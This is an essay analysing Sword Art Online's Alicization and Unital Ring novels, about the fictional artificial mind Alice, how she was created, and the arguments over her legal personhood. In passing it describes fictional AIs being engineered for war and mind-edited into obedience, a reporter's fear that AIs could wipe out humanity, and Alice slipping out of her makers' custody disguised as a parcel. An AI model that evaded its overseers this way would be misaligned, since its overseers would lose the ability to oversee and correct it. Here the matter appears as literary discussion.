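# Sword Art Online's Unital Ring arc and the legal status of Alice, a sentient AI

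## The Unital Ring novels and how Alice was made

*Sword Art Online* is a series of Japanese light novels (short illustrated novels, mostly for teenagers and young adults) written by Reki Kawahara and illustrated by abec. Unital Ring is its current story arc. One of the main characters is Alice, a mind that grew up inside a computer simulation and now lives in Japan in a humanoid robot. Kawahara raises but has not answered the question of whether the law should treat her as a person or as equipment that belongs to the people who made her. Much of the case on either side depends on how she came to exist, which he describes in more technical detail than most science fiction does.

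### The series and its current arc

Kawahara first self-published the story on the web between 2002 and 2008 under the name Fumio Kunori, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Sword Art Online* entry. The books began in 2009 and had sold over 30 million copies by 2022. In the first arc, ten thousand players log in to a virtual reality game and find that they cannot leave and that dying in the game kills them. Kazuto Kirigaya, who plays as Kirito, and Asuna Yuuki survive, and the later volumes follow them through other virtual worlds.

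Alicization, the arc of volumes 9 to 18 (2012 to 2016), introduces Alice and the Underworld, the simulated world where she was born. Volumes 19 and 20, titled *Moon Cradle* (both 2017), stay in the Underworld after she has left it. Unital Ring returns to the characters in the real world. Every game built with a common toolkit, the Seed, suddenly merges into a single survival game. Williams (2026) explains in *6 Years Later, Sword Art Online Fans Are Still Waiting* that players lose all the strength they had built up and cannot return if their avatar dies.

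The arc began with volume 21 on 7 December 2018, not in 2019 as some accounts have it.

| Volume | Unital Ring | Japanese release | English release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | I | 7 December 2018 | 19 January 2021 |
| 23 | II | 10 December 2019 | 9 November 2021 |
| 24 | III | 9 May 2020 | 3 May 2022 |
| 25 | IV | 10 December 2020 | 20 September 2022 |
| 26 | V | 8 October 2021 | 21 March 2023 |
| 27 | VI | 7 October 2022 | 22 August 2023 |
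| 28 | VII | 7 June 2024 | 8 July 2025 |
| 29 | VIII | 10 April 2026 | none yet |

There are eight Unital Ring volumes. Williams counts nine by including volume 22, *Kiss and Fly* (October 2019), which is a separate collection of short stories. Yen Press, the English publisher, likewise bills volume 28 as the seventh on its *Sword Art Online 28 (light novel)* page. Volume 30 had not come out by early December 2026. Kawahara's book that November was the tenth volume of *Progressive*, his retelling of the first arc. 蘇 (2026) reported in *台灣角川年終感謝祭首賣《Sword Art Online 刀劍神域 (29) Unital ring Ⅷ》特裝版情報解禁！即日起開放事前預購！* that the Taiwanese edition of volume 29 goes on sale on 11 December.

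A manga version has run since 2023, and Comicade's retail listing, *Sword Art Online Unital Ring TP Vol 03*, dates the third English volume to August 2026. The arc has no anime, so anyone who wants to know what happens to Alice in it has to read it. The television series ended with Alicization in September 2020, and six years later Williams could find no announcement of a continuation. The studio A-1 Pictures has a film coming in 2028, but Beveridge (2026), in *‘Sword Art Online the Movie*, describes it as an original story set after Alicization.

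### Growing a mind

The science in Kawahara's novels starts from the fluctlight, short for "fluctuating light". In volume 9 (Prologue II), Kazuto explains the idea to Asuna and their friend Shino Asada in a café. He works part-time testing a new brain interface for Rath, a company whose engineers believe that a pattern of light in the brain is a person's mind or soul. According to the Accel World Wiki, a fan reference for another Kawahara series with the same premise, the fluctlight consists of photons inside the microtubules, tiny tubes in the brain's cells. Kawahara borrowed this from quantum brain dynamics, a speculative theory that few neuroscientists accept but that is true within the story.

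Rath's machine, the Soul Translator, reads the pattern and writes to it. Kazuto compares the experience to dreaming and says he could not tell the machine's world from the real one.

Rath's machine could read a whole mind and therefore copy it, and Rath tried that first. Volume 10, chapter 2 ("Project Alicization"), has the fullest account. Asuna has tracked the comatose Kirito to the Ocean Turtle, Rath's floating research station, where the project's head, Seijirou Kikuoka, and its engineer, Takeru Higa, explain the project to her. They scanned adults, including Higa, and stored each copy in a lightcube, a crystal cube that holds one fluctlight. The copies could talk and remember their lives, but they broke down within minutes of understanding that they were copies. Higa demonstrates with a copy of himself, which argues, panics and breaks down while Asuna listens.

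The epilogue of volume 18 has an exception, in which Higa wakes a copy of Kirito made after he had spent two centuries of simulated time in the Underworld, and the copy calmly accepts that it is a copy. So the breakdown seems to depend on what a particular mind can bear, rather than on a physical limit on copying. In both scenes the original continues elsewhere, unaffected, so copying in these novels creates a second person rather than moving the first. This will complicate any law that has to count them.

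Rath avoided the problem by scanning newborn babies, who had no life to remember. Its engineers compared the scans and removed the individual differences, leaving a common template of a newborn human mind. When a couple in the Underworld has a child, the system loads a new copy of the template into an empty lightcube, and that copy grows into an artificial fluctlight. The fluctlight is a copy only in its starting state, because nobody else has lived the life that follows.

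A template can do little until it has a body, a language and somebody to bring it up, and the Underworld exists to provide these. Four members of Rath's staff entered the simulation and raised the first generation as parents in a small farming village, then left the grown children to have families of their own. In volume 12, chapter 7 ("The Two Supervisors"), Cardinal, a supervisory program that occupies a human body in the Underworld, tells Kirito that one of the four was a worse man than Rath had thought. Children in his care picked up his greed and his taste for controlling others, which led to the Underworld's feudal order, including a nobility that Rath had not designed.

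All this would have taken centuries if Rath had not sped up time in the Underworld. The Soul Translator can change the pace of a fluctlight's thinking, so a person inside can live through days while hours pass outside. For much of the project, Rath ran the Underworld at around a thousand times normal speed, or nearly three years a day. When volume 9 opens, generations of woodcutters in Rulid, Alice's home village, have been chopping at one gigantic tree for more than three hundred years. At that rate, less than four months would have passed outside.

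Kikuoka and Higa call the product a bottom-up AI. The bottom-up approach reproduces the structure of a human mind and lets it grow up, so nobody has to program the intelligence. They use "top-down" for an AI to which engineers keep adding knowledge and suitable responses until it behaves intelligently. Every earlier AI in the series is top-down, including Yui, whom Kirito and Asuna treat as their daughter. Higa complains that such programs cannot really deal with anything outside what they have learned.

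The distinction concerns how a mind came about, and a conversation would not necessarily reveal it. But it gives Alice an argument that Yui lacks. If Alice is a fluctlight just as a human being is, her makers have to explain why it should matter that she is in a crystal rather than a brain.

### Minds that could not disobey

Kikuoka, whom Kirito knew as an official concerned with virtual worlds, is an officer of Japan's Self-Defense Forces, and the Japanese state secretly backs Rath. Asuna works out that he wants minds that can kill in war. He wants to put artificial fluctlights in charge of unmanned weapons so that Japan can fight without losing human soldiers or relying on American technology. He does not deny that the fluctlights are minds, but he ranks the life of one human soldier above theirs. He hid this purpose from Kirito because he expected Kirito to object.

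By this standard the Underworld was a failure, since its people could not break a law. The Axiom Church, which governs the human lands, maintains a legal code called the Taboo Index, and people had obeyed it so completely that murder had disappeared. According to the Sword Art Online Wiki, Eugeo, Kirito's closest friend there, could not even think of breaking a rule at first. When a knight comes to arrest Alice in volume 9, Kirito goes for him with an axe while Eugeo stands frozen. Eugeo still has human qualities, and the English publisher's blurb on Yen Press' *Sword Art Online 10 (light novel)* page calls him Kirito's "oddly human NPC friend". An NPC is a game character that no player controls.

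The inhabitants must follow the wording of a rule, but its purpose doesn't bind them unless they happen to care about it, so their obedience is not a sign of goodness. In volume 11, chapter 5 ("Seal of the Right Eye"), two young nobles, Raios and Humbert, set out to rape two students after concluding that no rule forbids it. When Kirito cuts off Raios's arms, Raios can survive only by breaking the Index, and his mind collapses under the conflict. Quinella, the head of the Church, cannot murder because her parents once told her not to, so she experiments on dissidents instead, according to the Sword Art Online Wiki's *Integrity Knights* page.

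Rath could not tell whether the Underworld's inhabitants were obedient because of their lightcubes or their upbringing. To find out, it raised a real human there with his memories blocked, to see whether he would obey too. Rath chose Kirito because the subject needed long experience of moving about in virtual worlds, and he had more than almost anyone. He spent a childhood in Rulid with Eugeo and Alice Zuberg, the village chief's daughter, and afterwards remembered none of it.

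He turned out to be a bad influence, which suited Rath. The Sword Art Online Wiki's *Sword Art Online 9* page recounts the episode, which takes place in Prologue I. The three children, aged about eleven, look for ice in a forbidden mountain range and take a wrong turn to the border of the Dark Territory, which the Index forbids humans to enter. A wounded knight falls from the sky in front of them. Alice moves to help him without thinking, trips, and touches the soil on the far side with one hand. The next day a knight of the Church takes her away for interrogation and execution.

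Rath had found what it was looking for. The project's goal was already called A.L.I.C.E., for "Artificial Labile Intelligent Cybernated Existence", and the girl shared the name by coincidence. Kikuoka's team hoped to find out what set her fluctlight apart from the others and reproduce it. But time ran so much faster in the Underworld that a short delay outside meant years inside, and the Church altered her before the staff could secure her.

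Alice's stumble is weak evidence of free will. The stronger evidence seems to be the moment before it, when she cared more about a dying man than about the line on the ground. She may not have been the first, either. According to the wiki, about half of the thirty-one knights started out as people who broke the Index, some of them long before she did. The simplest explanation is that Rath's staff missed them because years went by every day in the world they were watching.

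The better evidence comes later, when inhabitants overcome a harder barrier. An inhabitant who seriously considers defying the Church feels a stabbing pain in the right eye, and the eye bursts if he persists. Late in the arc, readers learn that a traitor on Rath's staff planted this block. Eugeo is the first to break through, in volume 11, to stop the two nobles. Alice does so in volume 13, clearly on purpose, as an adult who has learned from Kirito what the Church did to her. Eugeo dies at the end of volume 14, so Alice is the one Rath can still bring out.

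### From Alice Zuberg to Alice Synthesis Thirty

By then she was no longer quite the girl from Rulid. Quinella could not kill her prisoners, so she turned them into unconditionally loyal guards called Integrity Knights. She did this with the Synthesis Ritual, a command that edits a fluctlight directly. A victim can be tricked into lowering the mind's protection by reciting a formula. Alice refused to recite it, so the Church spent three days forcing her protection down.

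According to the wiki's *Integrity Knights* page, Quinella blocked only her victims' most personal memories, because wiping everything would have destroyed their skills with sword and magic. She removed one fragment, usually the memory of the person the victim loved most, and replaced it with the Piety Module, a purple prism ten centimetres long that enters through the forehead. The module cuts the links to the victim's past, supplies false memories and compels loyalty to the Church. The new knight believes she came down from a heavenly world and never had a family. Strong reminders of the lost person can make the prism fall out, but the knight's memories return only if somebody also puts the missing fragment back.

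Nobody ever restores Alice's memories. The knight Alice Synthesis Thirty learns about Alice Zuberg from Kirito and at first assumes that she ought to give the body back. She asks only to see her younger sister, Selka, before she goes. But Quinella and Eugeo die, the memory fragment is lost, and the knight goes on living. She nurses Kirito, whose mind has shut down, in a hut outside Rulid, where Selka comes to know her. Her fluctlight has run in one lightcube since birth, so by a physical test she is Alice Zuberg, but her memories are those of a different person who is only a few years old, and she largely sees herself that way.

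In volume 15, chapter 16 ("Attack on Ocean Turtle"), an armed team with American backing storms the station to steal Alice. Its leader, Gabriel Miller, then enters the Underworld to hunt for her. The plan makes sense only because her mind is stored in a lightcube, a physical object that the team can carry away. In volume 18, Alice reaches a control console at the edge of the Underworld, the machinery ejects her cube, and the scientist Rinko Koujiro keeps it safe. Rath then builds a body for Alice and presents her to the press.

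All of this happens in 2026. The café conversation takes place on 29 June, the raid follows in early July, and Kirito wakes at the start of August. Yen Press' *Sword Art Online 21 (light novel)* page places the start of the new arc a year after his and Asuna's return, while the synopsis on Worlds Without End's *Sword Art Online 21* page places it a month after. Unital Ring begins in late September 2026, so a year is impossible, and a month is a little short but close enough. Alice has therefore been in the human world for less than three months when the arc begins, and no court or parliament has had much time to decide her legal status.

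## The press conference and the argument for Alice's rights

Rinko Koujiro presents Alice to the press on 1 August 2026, about three weeks after the raid on the Ocean Turtle. The scene is part of the epilogue to volume 18, which came out in Japan on 10 August 2016, according to Tokyo Otaku Mode's *Sword Art Online (Vol. 18) Alicization Lasting Now on Sale (Japanese)*. The anime shows it in the episode "Alice", first broadcast in September 2020. When Unital Ring begins, the public already knows that Alice exists, and Rath has asked people to treat her as a person.

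The scene was already in Kawahara's web version. Flere821, SAOfreak and tomtkp retell it question by question in *Sword Art Online Web Novel Summaries, Chapters 7-FINAL*. Experts on television have insisted that an AI like Alice is impossible, and Kirito's friends crowd into a café to watch the press conference. Rath uses a shell company as a front, and Rinko speaks for it because Kikuoka has faked his own death. Alice wears the uniform of the school that survivors of the first arc's death game attend. According to the fan site TV Tropes, her golden armour would have cost far too much to make.

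### Questions from the floor

Rinko takes questions before she gives her speech, and one reporter asks her to open Alice's head and show him the lightcube, so he can be sure Alice is really an AI. Alice answers instead, asking him to open his own head first to prove that he isn't a robot.

Alice's retort is a good one, since nobody in the room has ever checked for a brain before treating someone as a person. But the reporter's request is more reasonable than Kawahara makes it look. In the story's 2026, engineers can make a robot look human but not move like one, so a sceptic might reasonably suspect a trick. Alice's answer also doesn't settle whether she is conscious, because she lacks the kind of body that the reporter shares with everyone else he has ever believed to be conscious.

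Another reporter asks about using the AIs in industry. Rinko rules it out on the grounds that fluctlights are people, and says she intends to establish human rights for them. She argues that the alternative is to repeat the history of legalised slavery, which did damage that persists today. She would rather begin with negotiations than go through centuries of conflict first.

She also says that human and artificial fluctlights are not fundamentally different, since both can log in to the same virtual worlds. Logging in proves little by itself, because Yui, who has no fluctlight, can enter those worlds too. The Soul Translator is better evidence because it works on both kinds of mind. This is close to decisive for readers, who have seen it do so for ten volumes, but the reporters have only Rath's word that it does.

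Viewers commenting on Random Curiosity's *「アリス」 (Arisu) “Alice”* remember Rinko going further in the anime, suggesting that people might one day live with AIs, work with them and even marry them. The web summary has nothing about marriage. The director, Manabu Ono, told Eisenbeis in *Sword Art Online Director Manabu Ono and Character Designer Shingo Adachi* that Kawahara took part in the production meeting that decided what to cut or change for television, so Kawahara at least had a say in the differences.

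### The creator argument

The most important objection takes two forms. In the web version, a reporter points out that Japanese taxpayers paid for the AIs, so it isn't up to Rinko what happens to them. TV Tropes describes a blunter one, in which the reporter is appalled at the idea of living alongside such beings and says that humans may use them as servants because humans created them.

Rinko has no ready answer, and Alice stands up. She thanks the people of the real world for creating the Underworld and everyone in it. Then she asks whether they would obey without resisting if their own world turned out to have a creator who came down and demanded their obedience. The reporter cannot reply.

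His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Human beings made the artificial fluctlights.
2. Whoever makes something may use it as they like.
3. So human beings may use the artificial fluctlights as workers.

Alice accepts the first premise, and even thanks them for it, but she disputes the second. If it holds for everything anyone makes, it also holds for human beings who discover they have a maker, and hardly anyone would accept servitude for that reason. So making something cannot by itself give the maker a right to use it.

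She asks only what people would do, but people can resist a just demand, as thieves do when they resist arrest. Her reply works only if her listeners also think they would be right to resist, as most of them presumably do. Some religious believers hold that people owe their creator obedience, but claiming that they would owe it to a creator who wanted factory workers goes further.

Something like this had already happened in Alice's world. During the war at the end of Alicization, Gabriel Miller entered the Underworld as Vector, the god of the Dark Territory, and its armies obeyed him when he ordered them to cross a huge ravine on ten ropes. When American players began slaughtering his soldiers, Iskahn, the chief of the pugilists, could not order his own people to defend themselves until he had torn out his right eye. Miller had not made any of them, but he was using an account that Rath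 had made for a god, and they could not tell that he wasn't one.

Alice could also have attacked the first premise. Rath supplied the starting template, but a couple in Rulid raised her. And human parents make children without owning them. This ordinary example makes most of the same point as the visiting creator, and it's harder to dismiss as fantasy.

The reporter can still make a narrower claim, that makers may use whatever they make unless it is a person. Most people probably believe this already, and Alice's question doesn't refute it. The dispute then depends entirely on whether she is a person, and the fact that humans made her no longer counts for either side. I think this is a real win for her, but a smaller one than the silence in the room suggests.

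The reporter's point about taxes is stronger. The head of a laboratory cannot decide for a whole country how to treat a new kind of person, or commit the public to paying for the next thousand of them. But public funding cannot make Alice public property if she is a person, just as paying for maternity wards and schools does not give the public ownership of the children in them.

Alice finishes by telling the reporters that she has a hand to hold out in friendship to everyone in the real world, but no knees to kneel to them and no forehead to touch to the ground, "because I am human". She has a similar exchange in *Alicization Lycoris*, a video game that retells the arc with changes. According to TV Tropes, Quinella dismisses Alice in the game as a doll she made, and Alice thanks her because the experience taught her what being human means.

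Claiming to be human, rather than claiming that AIs deserve rights, suits Alice but does not help Yui, who has no fluctlight.

After Rinko's speech, which gets no applause, a reporter asks whether AIs might kill off the human race. Rinko says they won't unless humans attack first, but he is unconvinced because every film he has seen suggests otherwise. There are better reasons to worry than films. Rath spent years looking for a mind that could break rules, and nobody can promise how such a mind will behave, let alone a whole population of them. Alice is also a soldier, and TV Tropes credits her with more permanent kills than any other main character. None of this counts against her being a person, because human soldiers are dangerous too, but people who accepted her whole argument could still want to know what protects them. Alice never answers that question. She senses that Kirito is waking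 up, excuses herself and runs to him.

### Winning over the public first

Kikuoka watches all this on television with Higa, beside the unconscious Kirito and Asuna. Higa asks whether it was wise to reveal the fluctlights, since Japan can no longer turn them into secret weapons. Kikuoka doesn't mind, as long as the United States still has to worry that Japan might use them as weapons.

A few days later he visits Kirito in hospital and explains his fears. According to Flere821 and colleagues, the government would like to use the AIs for industrial production and out-produce China. It is holding back because of the scandal that would follow if the whole story came out, including the bribes that officials took and their deals with foreign powers. If it went ahead anyway, it would disband Rath, take Alice into custody and modify every lightcube.

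He plans to make this politically impossible before anyone tries it. He wants ordinary people to meet the Underworld's inhabitants in virtual reality, through the same Seed software that runs their games, and find out for themselves that there is no difference between them and humans. Recognition of the AIs' rights would come afterwards. He expects this to take a long time. Random Curiosity agrees, and notes that the Underworld depends on humans for its survival in the meantime.

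Virtual reality has a practical advantage here because a fluctlight needs no expensive robot to appear there and looks no more artificial than anyone else. Alice already plays *ALfheim Online*, the friends' usual game, with a new, weak character, and her swordsmanship and manner have won over many other players.

The war is evidence against the plan. Miller's team lured American players into the Underworld in groups of twenty thousand by advertising it as a test of a new game, and the players met its inhabitants face to face and killed them. So contact doesn't produce sympathy when people believe they are looking at game characters. They would first have to be told the truth and believe it. Their sympathy may also depend a good deal on which inhabitants they meet. The goblins of the Dark Territory are fluctlights just as Alice is, but a public charmed by a beautiful knight may not feel the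 same about them.

Rath also has an interest in the outcome, because if Alice is a person, the state cannot simply confiscate her as equipment, and the project survives. Rath owns or controls her body, her power supply and the world her sister lives in, and it organised the event at which she spoke. It did not tell the public about its military purpose. Kirito suspects that Kikuoka, having given up on forcing the Underworld's people to fight, might try to persuade them instead, since many are trained knights.

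However, Rath is arguing against its own right to sell what it made, which a company out for profit would be unlikely to do, and a biased advocate can still be correct. But the public has no independent way to check Rath's claims, so the rude request to look inside Alice's head seems more sensible. An outside expert with access to the lightcube and the Soul Translator could at least check whether Rath was telling the truth about how her mind works.

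Much of the campaign depends on Alice. In the next episode, Kirito calls her the representative of all the Underworld's people in their fight for rights, according to Random Curiosity's *「ニューワールド」 (Nyuu Waarudo)*. By then she has run away from the events where Rath was showing her off.

### What reviewers and viewers thought

Martin, in *Sword Art Online novel 18*, gave the book a B and praised its "interesting speculations about the future of AIs". He found Alice's part in the volume frustratingly small, and thought that what she does after leaving the Underworld matters more than anything she does inside it. He was warmer about the anime episode, calling it probably his favourite part of the whole arc because the entire franchise had been leading up to a new form of life entering the real world. Manga Bookshelf's *Sword Art Online, Vol. 18* (2020) calls the robot body "eyebrow-raising"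 and enjoys a joke about a large box, but doesn't mention the rights argument.

Random Curiosity admired the episode's treatment of AI ethics and thought the reporters' questions had a sinister, corporate slant. Bubbleblabber's *English Dub Review* found the reporters over the top and thought the scene dismissed criticisms of Alice instead of addressing them. That criticism seems right about the man who wants to open her head, and about the question on killing humans, which Kawahara drops as soon as Alice leaves the room. It's less fair to the creator argument, which Alice does answer.

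The most useful criticism came from a viewer in Random Curiosity's comments, who wrote that the reporters should have asked why anyone would create these AIs if not for their labour, because the bodies are expensive and no company would make them for free. Kawahara's answer is that the state paid because it wanted soldiers, but Rinko can't say so at a press conference. Now that the military reason has gone, that doesn't explain who would pay for the AIs that Rinko hopes will live and work among humans.

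International Business Times describes Rinko and Alice as trying to convince the press that the programme is good for humankind, which might attract funding. This argument sits awkwardly beside a claim to rights, since a person has rights whether or not she is useful. Another commenter suggested using Alice for space exploration, and nobody in the thread asked whether she would want to go. The commenter's reasons were that she needs no food or water, radiation wouldn't be a problem for her, and she probably wouldn't get bored on a ten-year trip to Pluto.

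The viewer who asked about money also worried that companies would hire AIs that did the work better than humans. Rinko's promise not to use them in industry doesn't remove this worry, because free AIs could apply for jobs themselves. But an AI that can refuse work and demand wages is less of a threat to human workers than one that an employer can own, so people who fear for their jobs have some reason to want Alice to win rights.

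## Alice's life in a machine body and the standing of the Underworld

After the press conference, Rath takes Alice to conferences and parties and shows her off as the first artificial person. She lives at Rath's branch in Roppongi, in central Tokyo, but disappears from it later in August. Rinko calls Kirito in alarm. He is about to search for her when a courier delivers a very large cardboard box to his door with Alice inside.

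### Delivered by parcel

TV Tropes treats the box as Alice's way of getting out of Rath. A viewer commenting on Random Curiosity thought she was protecting Kirito's family from attention, since she had just appeared on national television and somebody might want to harm her. Both could be true. But if she needed the box to get out, she can't have felt free to leave openly, only weeks after Rinko told reporters that Alice was a person.

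The trick works because Alice can pass for goods. A courier won't knowingly carry a person in a box but will carry a robot, and she looks enough like one if she keeps still. Gabriel Miller's team had counted on something similar when they came to steal her lightcube.

Although nobody has been cruel to Alice, Random Curiosity describes her as having an existential crisis because she grew up serving Quinella with a sword, then found a purpose in looking after Kirito while he was helpless, and is not needed for either in a mostly peaceful Japan. She says she is withering. Kirito answers that she represents all the people of the Underworld in the fight for their rights and carries the hopes of those who died, such as Eugeo and Bercouli, the commander of the Integrity Knights.

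This consoles her, but it's a heavy message for someone who has just run away from her public duties. It gives her a reason to go back to the conferences, when she might have preferred to hear that she could stop. The people she represents never chose her. Bubbleblabber complained that the episode leaves her future vague apart from more conferences and parties. Kirito has a firmer plan, which is to work at Rath when he graduates.

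Rinko agrees over the phone that Alice can stay for one night. That night, Alice tells Kirito's adoptive father, whom she addresses as "father", about his son's heroism in the Underworld.

### Living under Rath's roof

Yen Press's synopsis of volume 21 says Alice "has been given a physical body", while the one on Worlds Without End says she "managed to secure a life in the real world". The second wording gives Alice more credit for her situation, but the first is closer to her practical position because Rath provides her body and can stop doing so.

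Alice's machine body looks exactly like the one she had in the Underworld. It runs on electricity, so she doesn't need to eat, and it works well enough for her to ride behind Kirito on his motorcycle with her arms around him, to Asuna's annoyance. She can also receive messages without a phone. But she depends on other people to maintain the body, and those same people host her and organise her public appearances.

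Alice has some freedom. She has friends outside Rath, spends her leisure in online games, and nobody seems to punish her for the parcel. She owns the uniform of Kirito's school, but the students who join it in volume 21 are Argo, an information broker from the first arc, and a girl called Kamura Shikimi. It is less clear whether Alice could give up the conferences for good. She has run away from them once, for a night, and then returned to Rinko.

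Volume 27 has the clearest example of somebody deciding for Alice. When Kirito and Asuna log off from the Underworld, Rinko, the head of a laboratory, lets Alice stay to spend time with her sister Selka. Rinko is being kind, but Alice is a knight who has led troops in a war, and she still needs Rinko's permission to stay.

Alice is much freer in the Underworld. During her visit, forces from Admina, the Underworld's second planet, attack. An enemy fires three missiles at her, and stopping them badly damages her sword. Airy, who used to operate the lift in the Church's cathedral, urges her to retreat. Alice refuses out of pride as a knight, and survives because Kirito arrives with reinforcements. Nobody at Rath has a say in her decision, although the company could have lost the only artificial person it has shown to the public.

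Asuna needs help to get into the Underworld too. According to Manga Bookshelf's *Sword Art Online, Vol. 28* (2025), she has to persuade her father to drive her to Rath in the middle of the night so she can log in and join the fight. He has good reasons to object, after what virtual reality has done to her, but he accepts that she is nearly an adult and has to rescue the people she loves. Asuna has just turned nineteen and is growing out of her father's authority, but nothing in the story so far suggests that Alice will grow out of Rinko's.

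The reviews, synopses and fan pages on the eight volumes mention no legal decision about Alice, nor any owner, nationality, pending law or entry in a family register, Japan's record of its citizens' births and marriages. TV Tropes includes details as small as the number of scoops of ice cream she orders in a spin-off video game, so its editors are unlikely to have missed a court ruling, though they could have missed a passing remark. Her legal position is best treated as open. Rath acts as her guardian, but that doesn't establish whether Japanese law in the story regards it as her guardian, employer or owner.

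Rath may not be the only organisation Alice has to worry about. According to Anime Geek's *Sword Art Online: Unital Ring (Volume 21) released*, two companies, Kamura and RECT, acquired the Soul Translator technology after the raid. In volumes 3 and 4, a senior RECT researcher kept three hundred players captive and experimented on their brains to learn how to control minds. Rinko promised that nobody will put fluctlights to work in industry, but her promise binds Rath at most, and other firms may now have the machine that can read and write fluctlights.

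### Alice and Yui as players

Frogkun's *Thoughts So Far on Unital Ring, Sword Art Online's Newest Arc* (2019) sets out the rules of the game that gives the arc its name. Everyone, including Alice, starts again at level 1, and avatars stay in the world, defenceless, while their players are logged out. An announcement promises "everything" to the first player to finish, without explaining what that means. One of Frogkun's readers pointed out that Alice has an unfair advantage, because she needs only electricity and should never have to log out. She presumably still has to sleep, as people in the Underworld do.

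The change matters more for Yui. In *ALfheim Online* she was a pixie who flew beside her adoptive parents and gave them information. In Unital Ring she is a player who carries her own items and can fight. Joseph Anderson, whose *Sword Art Online: Unital Ring Full Arc Review* covers the arc up to volume 27, thinks she finally becomes a character in her own right. She saves the whole group in volume 25, and in volume 27 Kirito has to rescue her from kidnappers. Alice teaches her to use a sword. TV Tropes speculates that Alice has an ulterior motive and hopes Yui will come to see her, rather than Asuna, as her real mother.

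Inside the game, Kawahara treats Alice, a bottom-up mind, and Yui, a top-down one, alike. This equality is limited, because a game only has to track who controls an avatar, not whether the controller is conscious. Outside the game, Alice has a body and an organisation that publicly argues for her rights. Yui lives on Kirito's computer, and no one has held a press conference on her behalf. A commenter on Random Curiosity was "slightly miffed" that Alice got a body first, which is understandable because Yui had been in the series much longer.

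The characters' sympathies don't follow Rath's distinction very closely either. Alice cannot see even the simple NPCs of *ALfheim Online* as mere ones and zeros, and when the floating castle of New Aincrad falls at the start of the arc, she worries about the NPCs who lived there. Silica, one of Kirito's oldest friends, fights an NPC warrior from a local tribe and then befriends her. Manga Bookshelf's *Sword Art Online, Vol. 26* (2023) notes that the moral status of NPCs comes up again, and that Asuna comes close to breaking down over it. Asuna is clearly thinking of Kizmel, an elf whom she and Kirito befriend in *Progressive*.

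If Kizmel and Yui matter morally, then a mind can have a claim to rights without a fluctlight. This needn't weaken Alice's claim, because having a fluctlight could still be enough. But Rinko's public argument covers only fluctlights, so it gives a sceptic no reason to care about Yui, and Kawahara doesn't give the heroes who love her a better argument.

### The Underworld two centuries later

On the night she spends at Kirito's house, Alice receives a coded message containing a network address for the Underworld. She, Kirito and Asuna use it to log in and arrive in space, where a monster is chasing two aircraft. The pilots are descendants of Ronie and Tiese, two young women who served in the war, as the synopsis of volume 24 on Whakoom confirms. Bubbleblabber misidentifies them as Ronie and Tiese themselves.

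About two hundred years had passed in the Underworld since the war. Almost all of them passed within an hour of outside time, when the Underworld ran at its maximum speed at the end of the raid. Kirito and Asuna were trapped inside and became its rulers, and Higa later erased their memories of that time. According to the Sword Art Online Wiki, the Order of Integrity Knights was disbanded decades into their rule and replaced by an Order of Integrity Pilots. The Stellar Unification Council now governs, with armed forces that travel between planets.

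This makes Kirito's words to Alice look odder, because she left before any of these institutions existed, and the Underworld has a government that might prefer to speak for itself. The copy of Kirito that Higa woke in volume 18 would also be a better-informed advocate, since it still has the memories of ruling that Kirito has lost. Alice's advantage is that she can appear in person before cameras in Tokyo. She may be the best available spokesperson for the Underworld, but she has no authority to agree to anything on its behalf.

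The Underworld governs itself, but other people control the machine it runs on. That machine is aboard the Ocean Turtle and draws power from the station's nuclear reactor. During the raid, the attackers planted explosives at the reactor, and everyone in the Underworld survived because a digital copy of Akihiko Kayaba, the man who built the first arc's death game, took over a robot and stopped the explosion. Nobody in the Underworld's government or military could have stopped it. The population is also limited, because every newborn needs an empty lightcube and nobody inside can make one. People outside also control how fast time passes there.

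The council also cannot control who enters the Underworld. Manga Bookshelf's *Sword Art Online, Vol. 24* (2022) and the Whakoom synopsis together explain that someone enters from the real world without authorisation, and Kikuoka sends Kirito, Asuna and Alice back to investigate. An ordinary country's government would deal with an intruder itself, but here a Japanese officer notices the intrusion and picks the investigators. He has good reason to act, because the council cannot trace a connection from outside, but he also once planned to send the Underworld's people to war.

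In volume 24 they meet Eolyne Herlentz, the masked commander of the Integrity Pilots, who looks uncannily like the dead Eugeo. Manga Bookshelf's *Sword Art Online, Vol. 25* (2022) leaves open whether he is Eugeo reborn, a clone or a descendant. He helps Alice get back her sister Selka, who had herself frozen alongside Ronie and Tiese to wait for Alice's return. Selka has waited two hundred years, though Alice might never have come back and the Underworld might have lost power at any point. In volume 26 Kirito and Eolyne travel to Admina for the information needed to revive the three women. Most of the old Integrity Knights are frozen as well.

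In volume 28, the trouble on Admina becomes open war. Enemies abduct Eolyne and try to destroy the cathedral, which Alice defends with Fanatio, an old comrade who has just woken. Washinmura's *"Sword Art Online 29" Novel to be Released on April 10* (2026) gives the publisher's synopsis of volume 29 in English. In it, Eolyne is a prisoner of a rebel army and meets a "Witch" who is directing the rebellion and an "Intruder" from the real world. He decides to escape with a gigantic machine dragon, while Kirito keeps playing the game and waits for a chance to rescue him.

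The rebellion is more than an internal matter because an intruder from the real world is involved. The Underworld's people can die in this civil war, and the government under attack has no embassy in Tokyo through which to object. Reporters at the press conference worried about what AIs might do to humans, but the interference we know about in Unital Ring is by a human in the AIs' world.

### Whether the rights question has faded

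Kawahara has talked about the arc mostly as a plot he needs to finish. Anime Geek quotes him describing it beforehand as "one more big arc" that would go "back to the real world". In the afterword to volume 24, according to Anderson, he said that the game and the Underworld were supposed to connect. They had not properly done so by volume 29, and when they will meet is still an open question in that volume's synopsis. In the afterword to volume 26, he admitted that side stories distract him from advancing the plot. In an interview reported in Manga Passion's *Reki Kawahara über Ende von „Sword Art Online" und „Accel World"*, he said he wanted to bring both series to a satisfying end but couldn't say how long that would take.

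Kawahara has been clearer about his female characters. Morrissy, in *Sword Art Online Author Reki Kawahara Says Female Characters Should Not Be...*, reports a conversation between him, the manga artist Nio Nakatani and Ai Kayano, Alice's Japanese voice actor, in which he said that the women would become more active from then on. This matters more for Alice than for most of the others, because two sides fought over who would get her throughout the second half of Alicization. In volume 27, Kawahara follows her through the Underworld without Kirito or Asuna. But he doesn't say in any of these remarks how he thinks the law should treat her.

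Anime Geek claimed that human rights for AIs were a large factor at the start of Unital Ring, with Alice leading the way. This looks exaggerated. In the site's own summary of the opening, Alice and Asuna quarrel while Kirito tries to study, and Frogkun describes most of volume 21 as a relaxed adventure about saving a log house. Anderson's review of six volumes discusses the rivalry between Alice and Asuna at length but doesn't mention Alice's rights.

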